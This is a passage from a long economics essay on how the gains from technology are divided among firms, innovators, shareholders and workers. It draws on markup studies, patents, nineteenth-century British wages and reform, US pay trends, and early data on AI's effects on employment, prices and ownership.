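Variable inputs include materials and hourly labour. Responsiveness is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of them. If sales are 150, variable inputs cost 100 and responsiveness is 0.8, the ratio is 150/100 × 0.8 = 1.2, a markup of 20%. A firm that replaces workers with machines spends less on variable inputs, so sales divided by that spending rises. Its output should also become less responsive to those inputs. If the calculation misses that change, automation will look like market power. Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle (2026), in *Rising Markups or Changing Technology?*, examine this possibility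 by letting responsiveness vary much more from one factory to another than earlier studies did.

De Loecker and Eeckhout, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, still hold that market power has risen in the United States and around the world, citing profit rates and stock market values as well as markups. Jonathan Baker and Fiona Scott Morton defend the same conclusion, arguing that studies with very different methods and different weaknesses agree on it. Susanto Basu surveyed the methods and concluded that they could not show whether markups had stayed level or risen modestly. A modest average increase, with large increases at some leading firms, fits this evidence better than a tripling across the whole economy.

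### Why cheap copying can help the largest firms

In 2004 Nordhaus expected digital innovators to keep even less of the gain than other innovators. Information costs a lot to produce but almost nothing to copy, so he thought competition from imitators would quickly erode the profits. He calculated that the rise in technology share prices between 1995 and 2000 made sense only if innovators could keep about 90% of the benefit. That would have added $5.8 trillion to the value of their firms, compared with $410 billion if they kept 7%.

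Guellec (2021), in *Digital Innovation and the Distribution of Income*, starts from the same fact about copying but reaches a different conclusion. A software company pays once to write a program and can then serve another million customers at almost no cost, so the company with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. Many products also become more useful as more people use them. Large firms can also protect their position by keeping their data from rivals and buying promising start-ups. A better product may still take the whole market from them, and investors demand higher returns for that risk.

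Guellec finds that these extra profits go mainly to shareholders, top executives and a few key employees, while average employees get little. This matters for Nordhaus's estimate because company accounts record the salary of an executive or star programmer as a cost, not as profit. Nordhaus's data also end in 2001, before most of today's largest digital markets took shape. The innovators' share may well have risen since, especially in software, but we can't tell by how much from the disputed markups.

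### Patents as a policy choice

Dean Baker, an economist at CEPR, argues that people wrongly blame technology for inequality that the law creates. In his review of *Power and Progress*, he writes that Bill Gates "would still be working for a living" if the government did not punish people who copy Microsoft's software. He also cites Moderna, which the American government paid to develop a Covid vaccine and then allowed to control its distribution, and five people became billionaires. In his view, patents and copyrights are government interventions that send income upwards, and a country can choose to weaken them.

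In the shirt example, the patent alone keeps the price at 99 instead of 80, which supports Baker on the mechanism. The usual reply is that without the patent there might be no machine, and shirts would still cost 100. Baker partly accepts this, saying there would arguably have been less technological progress without such monopolies, depending on what replaced them.

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) offers newer evidence that innovation is worth encouraging. The United States spends about 2.7% of its national income on research and development, and its income per person grows by about 1.8% a year. If the research causes all of that growth, each dollar spent on it raises income by about 67 cents a year, permanently. At a discount rate of 5%, that extra income is worth about $13 today. The return is lower if new ideas spread slowly or if some growth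 comes from other activities, but Jones and Summers still find it high under plausible assumptions.

They did not measure how much innovators keep. But a firm that just earned back its dollar with a normal return would receive about a thirteenth of that benefit, or 8%. Nordhaus's figure of 2.2% is lower because it leaves out the normal return. Both calculations suggest that firms have too little reason to innovate, and Guellec adds that holding innovation back would not make poorer people better off.

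This is a strong argument for paying innovators, but it does not show that patents are the best way to pay them. Cotton spinning improved enormously after Arkwright lost his patent. Drugs are a harder case, because a company may spend years on tests and then face a rival who can copy the pill cheaply. Governments can also pay for research directly, as the United States did with Moderna, and let any firm make the product. Taxpayers, rather than the people who need the product, would then pay for the invention.

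## Comparing periods and countries to see what spreads the gains

Patent law partly determines how much of a saving an innovator keeps. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that law and politics also determine how much workers get. Their argument, which Acemoglu and Johnson restate in their article on Ricardo, has four steps:

1. Higher output per worker raises wages only if technology also creates work for people.
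2. Even then, workers gain only if they can claim a share, usually through unions or votes.
3. Both conditions depend on who has power, because powerful people choose which technologies to develop and write the laws on voting and bargaining.
4. So technical progress does not automatically benefit workers.

The rival view explains the spread of gains without politics. As in Allen's explanation of Engels' pause, owners invest their high profits until capital is no longer scarce. Employers then compete for workers and bid up wages. This happens sooner if the population grows slowly. City Journal adds that workers compete with other workers rather than with employers, and that many raise their pay by learning a better-paid trade such as welding. The economics blog Conversable Economist argues that technology and population are more likely than selfishness to cause changes that last for decades,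 because people are always selfish. But their power to act on that selfishness does change, for instance when a government legalises strikes.

If capital accumulation alone spreads the gains, wages should rise once there is enough capital, even for workers with neither votes nor unions. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, those workers' wages should lag.

### British wages rose before workers could vote

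Britain widened workers' rights in stages over almost a century:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1824–25 | Parliament legalises unions, then restricts what strikers may do |
| 1832 | First Reform Act gives the vote to more property holders |
| 1833 | Factory Act bars children under nine from most textile mills and creates inspectors |
| 1847 | Ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills |
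| 1867 | Many working men in towns gain the vote |
| 1871–75 | Unions gain secure legal status, and breaking a work contract stops being a crime |
| 1880 | School becomes compulsory up to the age of ten |
| 1884 | Many working men in the countryside gain the vote |
| 1908–11 | Old-age pensions, then health and unemployment insurance |

According to Crafts's figures, the average real wage rose by 35% between 1830 and 1860. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that it grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. Hardly any workers could vote then, and few belonged to a union. Even in 1868, the first Trades Union Congress represented only about 118,000 people. Wages therefore began to rise about thirty years before most of the political changes credited with raising them.

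These dates support only part of the rival view. On Allen's estimates, capital had caught up with the workforce by about 1850. But population growth hardly slowed, so a slowdown cannot explain the improvement.

The later decades are harder to interpret. In Allen's figures, real wages grew almost twice as fast from 1860 to 1900 as in the previous thirty years, while unions and the vote spread. Growth in output per worker did not speed up. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) even describes total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) as growing slowly after 1870. Something other than faster technical progress must have helped wages, possibly stronger unions, the end of the capital shortage or cheap American grain.

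Unions were probably too small to explain much of the rise in real wages directly. In 1892, when regular membership records begin, they had about 1.6 million members, roughly a tenth of workers. If they raised their members' pay by 10%, they raised the average wage by about 1%, while the average real wage rose by 89% between 1860 and 1900. Employers may also have raised pay to keep unions out, but that effect would have to be many times larger than the direct one to explain much of the rise.

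Compulsory schooling came too late to explain the turn in wages. A child who was five in 1880 started full-time work around 1890, and most young adults could already sign their names in 1870. Pensions and national insurance came later still.

Politics probably did more to shorten hours and reduce child labour than to raise wages. On the estimates cited earlier, the average working year fell by about 600 hours between 1830 and 1870. The Factory Acts limited only the hours of women and children, but many mills could not run without them, so men often went home earlier too. But the law may explain only part of these changes. Nardinelli has argued that child labour in textile mills was already declining before the 1833 Act, because families were getting richer and newer machines needed fewer children.

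### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

Workers without votes can still influence a government by frightening it. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, distinguishes the power that laws give people from the power they have in practice because they are rich, well organised or able to riot. With James Robinson, he has argued that elites widen the vote to prevent a revolution. Votes are harder to take back than a promise of cheaper bread, which would not calm a crowd for long because the elite could break it once the danger had passed.

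The Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, came between two general elections. The second, in spring 1831, was in effect a referendum on widening the vote, which the Whigs and a few Radicals supported and nearly all the Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, used this timing to test whether nearby riots made voters support reform. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies, finding an average of 9.5. They compared constituencies that had elected similar shares of Whigs in 1826, and adjusted for local jobs, population, corruption and the rules on who could vote.

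Each extra riot nearby raised the share of seats that Whigs and Radicals won by 0.47 percentage points. Their average share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck conclude that the riots explain about half of this rise, but multiplying their own figures of 0.47 points per riot and 9.5 riots gives 4.5 points, about a third of the 13.7-point increase.

Two checks support the link. The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before nearly all of them. They probably would have if rioters had simply been active in places that already favoured the Whigs. Riots 50 to 75 km away also had no clear effect, which suggests that voters reacted to what they saw nearby.

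The riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck also used walking time from Sevenoaks as an instrument. Separately, they compared each constituency that had riots with a similar one that had few or none. Both methods gave estimates two to five times the simple one, enough to explain the whole rise. But Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, finds that the gap between the instrumental and simple estimates is an artefact of assuming that every riot had the same effect everywhere. The simple estimate is therefore safer to rely on.

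On 22 March 1831 the House of Commons approved the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied that vote and found that peaceful campaigning and self-interest both mattered, self-interest especially among members from counties that would gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence on members' votes, but violence in the countryside did not. Labourers' riots may therefore have helped to elect reformers without persuading the politicians already in Parliament.

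The labourers got little from the Act they had helped to bring about. It roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but left farm labourers out. Two years later the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law designed to make relief harsher. The reforms of 1867 and 1884 also followed unrest, but by then political organisations were leading much of it. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. Together these studies give good support to the idea that unrest can widen the vote, but they do not measure how the wider vote then affected wages.

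### Garment workers in China and Bangladesh

Noahpinion's *Book review*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, offers a more direct test by looking at China and Bangladesh, which industrialised with descendants of the textile machines that Acemoglu and Johnson blame for hardship in Britain. Chinese garment workers' wages rose sharply while China made most of the world's clothes, and incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990.

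China fits Acemoglu and Johnson's argument especially poorly. It has no competitive national elections and bans independent unions, so its workers had little political power, but their wages still rose fast. Heavy investment and competition among employers for rural migrants explain this better than bargaining does.

The comparison with Britain is not quite fair, since China could buy machines that others had spent a century improving and sell the clothes to countries that were already rich. Machines also took over work that British weavers already did, whereas many Chinese garment workers had come from poor farms. And by most estimates, labour's share of Chinese income fell between the mid-1990s and 2007, so wages rose fast but more slowly than output. Workers can evidently gain a great deal without political power, though they might have gained more with it.

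### Can anyone choose the technology?

Acemoglu and Johnson also believe that societies can choose technologies that help workers. *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) contrasts software that helps mechanics find faults with self-checkouts. The software makes mechanics more valuable to employers. Self-checkouts mostly shift scanning from cashiers to customers, so they displace cashiers without making food much cheaper.

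They credit new tasks for much of the improvement in British wages after about 1850. Noahpinion replies that this explanation may be circular. If we call a technology good for workers because wages rose after it arrived, the theory cannot be proved wrong. The telegraph, for example, created jobs for operators but replaced messengers, and nobody has counted both. The criticism is fair for the telegraph but weaker for industrial robots, because economists can count robots without looking at wages first.

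In Noahpinion, Noah Smith also finds no example in the book of a union or government persuading a firm to develop a different technology for the sake of its workers. When American unions dealt with new machinery in the 1960s, they asked for training, which helps workers use the machine the firm has already chosen. Inventors may not know in advance whether their machine will create more work than it destroys. Smith would rather leave technology alone and raise workers' share afterwards, through industry-wide bargaining or wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital.

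In *Economists Being Economists*, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz writes that he thinks "choice" explains very little. It is a truism that things could have been different, he writes, and it does not show that any particular alternative was possible. He reads the book's own examples as showing that firms adopted technology that suited workers when labour was scarce and workers were politically strong, so the firms had no choice. If he is right, the two views are less opposed than they seem, since firms were responding both to a market condition, scarce labour, and to workers' political strength, which is not one.

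CEPR agrees that power matters, but criticises the book for treating high incomes at the top as a natural result of markets. Video calls would let Americans consult doctors in India who earn a tenth as much as American doctors. CEPR argues that politically powerful professions have blocked such competition, while factory workers had to compete with low-paid workers abroad. The same technology can therefore lower one group's pay but not another's, depending on which group the law protects.

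### American pay since 1945

The United States is a harder case for the rival view. It already had plenty of capital, competitive labour markets and a wide franchise by 1970, but typical pay then fell far behind productivity. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, published the best-known figures:

| Period | Output per hour | Hourly pay of typical workers |
|---|---|---|
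| 1948–1973 | +97% | +91% |
| 1973–2013 | +74% | +9% |

Typical workers here are production workers and others without managerial duties, who make up about four-fifths of employees in private firms. Their pay includes an estimate of benefits such as health insurance, and the institute adjusts it for consumer prices.

Many economists think that these figures exaggerate the gap, because they compare quantities that need not move together. An exact formula connects them:

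typical real pay = productivity × labour share × (output prices ÷ consumer prices) × (typical pay ÷ average pay)

The next table uses invented numbers of a plausible size, with every index starting at 100.

| What is measured | Index at the end |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, after growth of 70% | 170 |
| Average pay at output prices, if the labour share falls by a twentieth | 162 |
| Average pay at consumer prices, if these rise 12% more than output prices | 144 |
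| Typical pay, if average pay rises 25% more | 115 |

People on different sides of the debate often rely on different rows. Noahpinion argues that pay has largely kept up with productivity, which is roughly true of the second row. It corrects Acemoglu and Johnson for calling falling real wages a major American trend, pointing out that real hourly pay including benefits has risen consistently since 1973, if a little more slowly than before. That is true of average pay, which includes the salaries of chief executives. In this example, average pay would rise by 44% while typical pay rose by 15%.

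The prices used to adjust pay for inflation also matter. Adjusting by output prices gives the product wage, while adjusting by consumer prices gives the real wage. The choice of consumer price index also affects the result. Using an index that rises 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than another adds about 17% to measured real pay over forty years.

Counting benefits also makes a difference. Wages alone understate what firms pay because they leave out employers' growing spending on health insurance. But counting that spending in full can overstate what workers gain, since premiums may rise without the care getting any better.

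None of these corrections removes the gap in the last row, where typical pay falls behind average pay. However, Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2018) found that when productivity growth was one percentage point higher, median pay growth was about 0.7 to 1 point higher. This suggests that productivity growth still raises typical pay, but other forces have been holding typical pay down at the same time.

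Slow productivity growth was one reason for slow pay growth, as Noahpinion argues. Output per hour grew by about 2.7% a year before 1973 and 1.4% a year afterwards. If productivity and typical pay had both kept growing at the old rate, typical pay would have risen from 100 in 1973 to 295 by 2013. If pay had kept pace with the slower productivity growth, it would have reached 174. It actually reached 109. The productivity slowdown therefore cut typical pay in 2013 by 41%, and pay growing more slowly than productivity cut the remainder by a similar proportion, 37%.

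The pattern is similar for family incomes, but distribution matters more. Loungani reports that about 90% of American children born in 1940 went on to earn more than their parents, but only half of those born in 1984 did. Raj Chetty and colleagues (2017) calculated that restoring the faster growth of the earlier period would have raised the share for children born in 1980 from 50% to 62%, while distributing the actual growth as widely as it was for the 1940 generation would have raised it to 80%.

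### Automation, unions and education

Acemoglu and Johnson think automation and new tasks were roughly in balance for much of the twentieth century. Henry Ford's factories, for example, replaced craftsmen but also needed designers, machine operators and clerks. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, the balance broke down after about 1970, when automation continued but new tasks for people without degrees became rarer.

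Acemoglu and Restrepo tested part of this in 2022 by sorting American workers into groups by education, age, sex and ethnicity. The groups whose pay fell furthest behind had specialised in routine jobs in industries that automated quickly. The automation of such jobs accounts for between 50% and 70% of the changes in pay between groups from 1980 to 2016. This is strong evidence that automation affects pay gaps between groups, though it does not cover differences within groups, such as the rise in executive pay. Noahpinion points out that one result from Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier robot study fits less well, since investment in information technology in general had either no effect or a positive effect on jobs and wages.

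Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld (2011) estimated that the decline of unions explains between a fifth and a third of the growth in hourly wage inequality among American private-sector workers between 1973 and 2007. The larger figure is for men, whose union membership fell from 34% to 8%. The estimate includes an effect on non-union workers, whose employers may match union pay to keep them. City Journal's point about competition between workers implies that union pay instead pushes some workers into crowded non-union jobs. If so, part of the union members' gain comes from other workers.

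Education may matter even more. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz describe a race between technology, which raises the demand for educated workers, and schools, which raise the supply. For most of the twentieth century the supply grew fast enough to limit pay differences. After 1980 the number of American graduates grew more slowly, and their pay rose relative to that of other workers. David Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) attribute 75% of the rise in wage inequality between 1980 and 2000 to wider pay gaps between education levels, but only 38% of the rise between 2000 and 2017.

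The lowest figures for automation and unions add up to 70%, and adding 75% for education makes 145%. The total exceeds 100% partly because the studies cover different periods and measure inequality differently, but mainly because the causes overlap. If a car worker without a degree loses a union job to a robot, one study may attribute the lost pay to automation, another to the loss of union membership and a third to the lack of a degree. Reversing any one cause would therefore achieve at most its estimated share, and possibly well below it.

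### Rich countries with the same machines

Firms in Western Europe bought the same computers and robots as American firms after 1980, but incomes diverged. The *World Inequality Report* of 2018 gives these shares of income before tax:

| | 1980 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, United States | about 10% | 20% |
| Top 1%, Western Europe | about 10% | 12% |
| Poorest half, United States | about 20% | 13% |
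| Poorest half, Western Europe | about 24% | 22% |

The 2022 edition puts the share of the top 1% in 2021 at about 19% in the United States, 13% in Germany and Britain, and 10% in France.

These are incomes before tax, so the welfare state is not the main explanation. Thomas Blanchet, Lucas Chancel and Amory Gethin (2022) found that the United States redistributes a larger share of its national income to poorer people than any European country does. European incomes are more equal mainly because pay and profits are more equal before taxes and benefits. Schooling, wage bargaining and minimum wages are therefore likelier explanations than benefits, although free schools and health care can also affect what people earn.

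Labour shares also diverged, but later. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton (2020) adjusted for differences in how countries count housing and self-employment, and found that labour's share was fairly stable in every major rich economy except the United States, where it fell sharply after 2000. Noahpinion attributes a modest American decline mostly to rising land values. That explanation is hard to reconcile with these figures, or with the record low of 2026, because the official measure excludes the rental value of owner-occupied homes.

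Unions fit this pattern in some countries and not in others. In both France and the United States, about a tenth of workers belong to a union. But French governments extend union agreements to almost all employees, while American governments do not, so membership alone is a poor measure of bargaining power. Sweden has some of the strongest unions in the world, but its top 1% have still gained since 1980, from a very low starting point.

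Britain is an exception. *Has the Tide Turned for Trade Unions* reports that union membership peaked at over 13 million in 1979 and has since more than halved. It was 6.6 million in 2025, or 22.4% of employees, according to *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026). Yet labour's share of income held fairly steady on Gutiérrez and Piton's figures, while the top 1%'s share roughly doubled. The salaries of bankers and executives count as labour income, so labour's share can hold steady while ordinary employees fall behind.

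British union members earned 5.3% more per hour on average than other employees in 2025, down from 10.3% more in 2019, according to the TUC, the federation of British unions. This comparison doesn't adjust for age, education or job, so it is weak evidence of how unions affect pay.

New tasks don't guarantee rising pay either. Acemoglu and Johnson praise Japanese carmakers for combining robots with new work for their employees, but Noahpinion notes that manufacturing wages in Japan have been falling since the early 1990s, while American wages stagnated. Japan's long economic slump, which better-designed jobs could not have prevented, probably explains much of this.

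### When many causes move together

German and American firms used similar robots, but manufacturing workers did better in Germany, so new machines alone do not determine how a country divides its income. It is much harder to tell which differences between the two countries were responsible, because Germany has stronger unions, more apprenticeships, seats for workers on company boards and a large trade surplus. With only about twenty rich countries to compare and at least as many plausible causes, several explanations will fit the evidence equally well.

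Comparing periods has the same weakness. In the three decades after 1945, the United States had strong unions, fast-growing schools, high taxes on top incomes, little immigration and few foreign competitors, and productivity grew fast. Nearly all of that changed in the following decades, so supporters of unions and supporters of free markets can each credit the earlier period's widely shared gains to their preferred cause.

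Causes also affect one another. Rising wages make it easier to pay union dues, and a shortage of workers makes strikes more effective, so unions may grow because pay is rising. In Acemoglu's scheme, the rich can also use their money to influence later laws, so inequality that results from politics can in turn affect politics.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson faced this problem when they asked whether good institutions make countries rich. Income and the rule of law are closely correlated, but this may be because rich countries can afford better courts. For former colonies, they used the death rates of early European settlers as an instrument, arguing that Europeans settled and built better institutions where fewer of them died of disease. A similar instrument is hard to find for rich countries since 1980, because the factors that decided which of them kept strong unions were more closely tied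 to wages.

In 1935 Congress gave American workers a legal right to organise, and during the Second World War a federal board helped unions to recruit in firms with military contracts. Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Suresh Naidu (2021) compared states where these policies raised union membership by different amounts, mainly because their existing industries differed. They found that unions reduced inequality and explain a significant part of its steep fall between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. This is the best evidence here that politics can spread gains that markets had left concentrated. However, union members at the time had much less schooling than other workers, so the same increase in membership might reduce inequality less today.

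## Early data on AI and how far the historical record applies to it

AI systems that write text and computer code came into general use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years is short by the standards of earlier machines. In 1797, almost three decades after the first spinning mills, a survey still found hardly any places where women lacked work. Data on AI can show where effects have begun, but small effects so far do not rule out large ones later.

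### Young Americans in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers a month. It ranks occupations by how far AI language models could take over their tasks, and calls the highest-ranked ones, such as software development and customer service, "exposed".

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
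|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

The first two rows show no sign of mass job loss. But for every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if they had kept pace with other people their age, so there are 19% fewer than expected. The same calculation gave 15% a year earlier, and older workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

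A comparison like this can show that two groups have diverged, but not why. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and list several reasons for doubt. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In a 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen add that their estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method when they adjust for each firm's overall hiring.

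Higher interest rates, which also discourage hiring, are the main rival explanation. They fit the recent data poorly, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms. The result on education is harder to interpret because AI is especially good at knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

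The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research groups, produced a larger estimate, reported by Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. The groups projected white-collar employment to the present from its growth between 2005 and 2019 and got 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million below the projection. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

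The fall since 2023 is real, but the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on whether the old trend would have continued. If white-collar jobs would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the estimate falls by about 1.1 million. The groups say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap.

### Danish workplaces that use AI and those that don't

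Neither of the American studies has data on which employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, got this information by asking workers. Their latest survey covers 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. They matched the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after chatbots arrived.

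Average earnings and hours were the same for both groups. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no larger effect among people who used chatbots daily. Rigid contracts are unlikely to explain this, because Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, and most of these workers renegotiate their pay every year.

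Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their employment of young workers more than other workplaces did. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation of the American figures, that firms adopt AI and stop hiring graduates.

The Danish comparison doesn't fully rule out an effect of AI on hiring. A firm without chatbots may hire less because it expects to need fewer people soon, or because it is losing customers to a firm that uses chatbots. Comparing the two firms would miss both effects, much as comparing two towns can miss the effect of robots on the whole country. The Danish data also end in 2024, and the American gap has widened since then. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, notes that newer models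 can complete longer and longer software tasks.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 and found an effect on pay but not on employment. They estimated that real wage growth fell after 2023 by 6.7% in occupations that use AI heavily and by 24.3% for service workers. The pay result contradicts the payroll and Danish studies, which both found pay unchanged. Low-paid Americans had received unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, so their wage growth would probably have slowed even without AI.

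If AI is causing the American gap, it is hurting new entrants most, as robots did in German factories, whereas automatic telephone exchanges hurt existing workers most. Many young Germans went to university instead, but that may help less this time, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the losses are in occupations that rely on formally taught knowledge. Experienced workers are gaining jobs in occupations that rely on knowledge learned in practice, which is hard to acquire without a first job.

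### Cheaper AI and dearer chips

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold every year. By comparison, the real price of cotton yarn took about forty years to fall eightfold. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later.

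The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is less than fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition forces prices down. That would fit the pattern Nordhaus found in American business.

Falling prices also change what AI does to wages. The mediocre machine that does a £10 task for £9.80 saves 20p. If its cost falls 13-fold in a year, it does the task for 75p and saves £9.25. With the same fall, a machine that cost £10.20, which no firm would have bought, costs 78p. Cheaper AI therefore makes each displacement more productive and makes many more displacements profitable.

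The 13-fold figure measures the cost of passing tests, which is only part of the cost of getting work done. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a business also pays for failed attempts and for someone to check the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Another suspected that investors are subsidising the prices by covering AI companies' losses. That is less of a worry for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

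Consumers have seen little of the saving yet. Carollo and colleagues find that building data centres for AI has pushed up the price of memory chips. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because software now includes AI features. Together, these increases were enough to raise American inflation. Cotton buyers also had to wait for lower prices until Arkwright's rivals had built their mills, though a chip shortage may not last as long as a patent.

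### What the building boom has added to output

American investment in data centres and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the boom has raised American output by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the extra spending by people whose shares have gone up. By the third quarter of 2026, this investment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of national income, but the paper assumes that three-quarters of the extra equipment and construction is imported, which adds nothing to American output.

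These figures measure the effect of building the machines and leave out what people produce with them. Furman sees signs of a gain in productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues agree, and think the recent pickup in American productivity mostly predates AI. So there may not yet be much of a gain to share. A worker whose pay has not risen since 2022 has not necessarily lost out to AI's owners, because the owners' gains so far have come more from expected profits than from actual output.

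Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that the AI investment boom will grow, taking an average of 3.6% of American national income a year between 2025 and 2032, a larger share than the canals, railways or electrification took. Furman's figures show private investment outside data centres and their equipment falling from 16.8% of national income in 2023–24 to 16.1%. If data centres are drawing money away from other workplaces, people there may have to wait for better tools and buildings. This would be a little like the shortage of capital in Allen's account of the years after 1800. Furman shows interest rates rising in response to the boom, but nobody has measured how much of the fall in other investment the boom caused.

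### Who owns and controls the companies

Shareholders have already gained a great deal. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Those seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Anyone with a pension fund may own some of these shares, but ownership is very unequal. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares households hold outside workplace pensions.

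Control is even more concentrated. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Founders also hold most of the votes at Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, although other people own most of the shares.

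Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that they can do so without losing their votes. If they keep the pledge, most of their personal gain will go to other people. But this would spread the gains differently from higher wages, because donors choose who benefits, while workers who bargain for higher pay decide how to spend it. The pledges also cover only the founders' shares, not the gains that go to other investors or suppliers.

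Suppliers may end up with a large part of the gains. The filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Much of what customers pay for Claude will therefore go to data centre owners and chip makers. Toms similarly argued that part of cotton mills' profits had gone to lenders and suppliers. Share prices and voting rights can show who has a claim on future profits, but those profits may be far larger or smaller than investors now expect.

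### Are the early factories a warning?

In their article on Ricardo, Acemoglu and Johnson apply their argument about new tasks and bargaining power to AI. They fear that AI will raise average productivity while replacing many workers and making the remaining jobs worse, as factories did when they put weavers under close supervision.

Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, says this warning is based on a misreading of history. In ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, he argues that British wages did not take fifty years to rise, and that labour's share of income hardly changed between 1820 and 1870. In his account, bad harvests and war debts held incomes down, and productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830, so there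 was little new output for anyone to capture. Firms that installed machines had to cut prices to match rivals with the same machines, so they could not keep the savings for long.

Much of this agrees with Crafts's and Harley's evidence. Atkinson's claims about the labour share and competition in cotton are well supported, but his evidence on wages is older than he suggests. He quotes a 1983 article by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson in the Economic History Review, which found larger gains after 1820 than optimists had claimed. Feinstein's 1998 wage index showed much smaller gains, and most later estimates are closer to his.

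Atkinson is also responding to a claim about averages, but the strongest evidence for a warning comes from particular trades. The labour share could stay level while the handloom weavers' pay collapsed. A legislator could accept Atkinson's account of national income and still want a plan for the people whose trade disappears.

His point about slow productivity growth is a reason for caution in both directions. If wages rose slowly because the early machines barely touched the rest of the economy, a technology that spreads quickly to every office could raise pay much faster than cotton machinery did. It could also, unlike anything in the British record, displace people in many trades at once, leaving fewer growing trades for them to move into.

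### What happens when capital can replace labour

AI would differ more fundamentally from earlier technologies if it made capital a closer substitute for labour. In Allen's account, wages caught up once capital became plentiful, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. If AI can do most of what workers do, the elasticity could rise above one, and more capital would then lower labour's share of income instead of raising it.

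Suppose that workers start with 60% of income. In the usual textbook model, if capital per worker grows k-fold and technology does not otherwise change,

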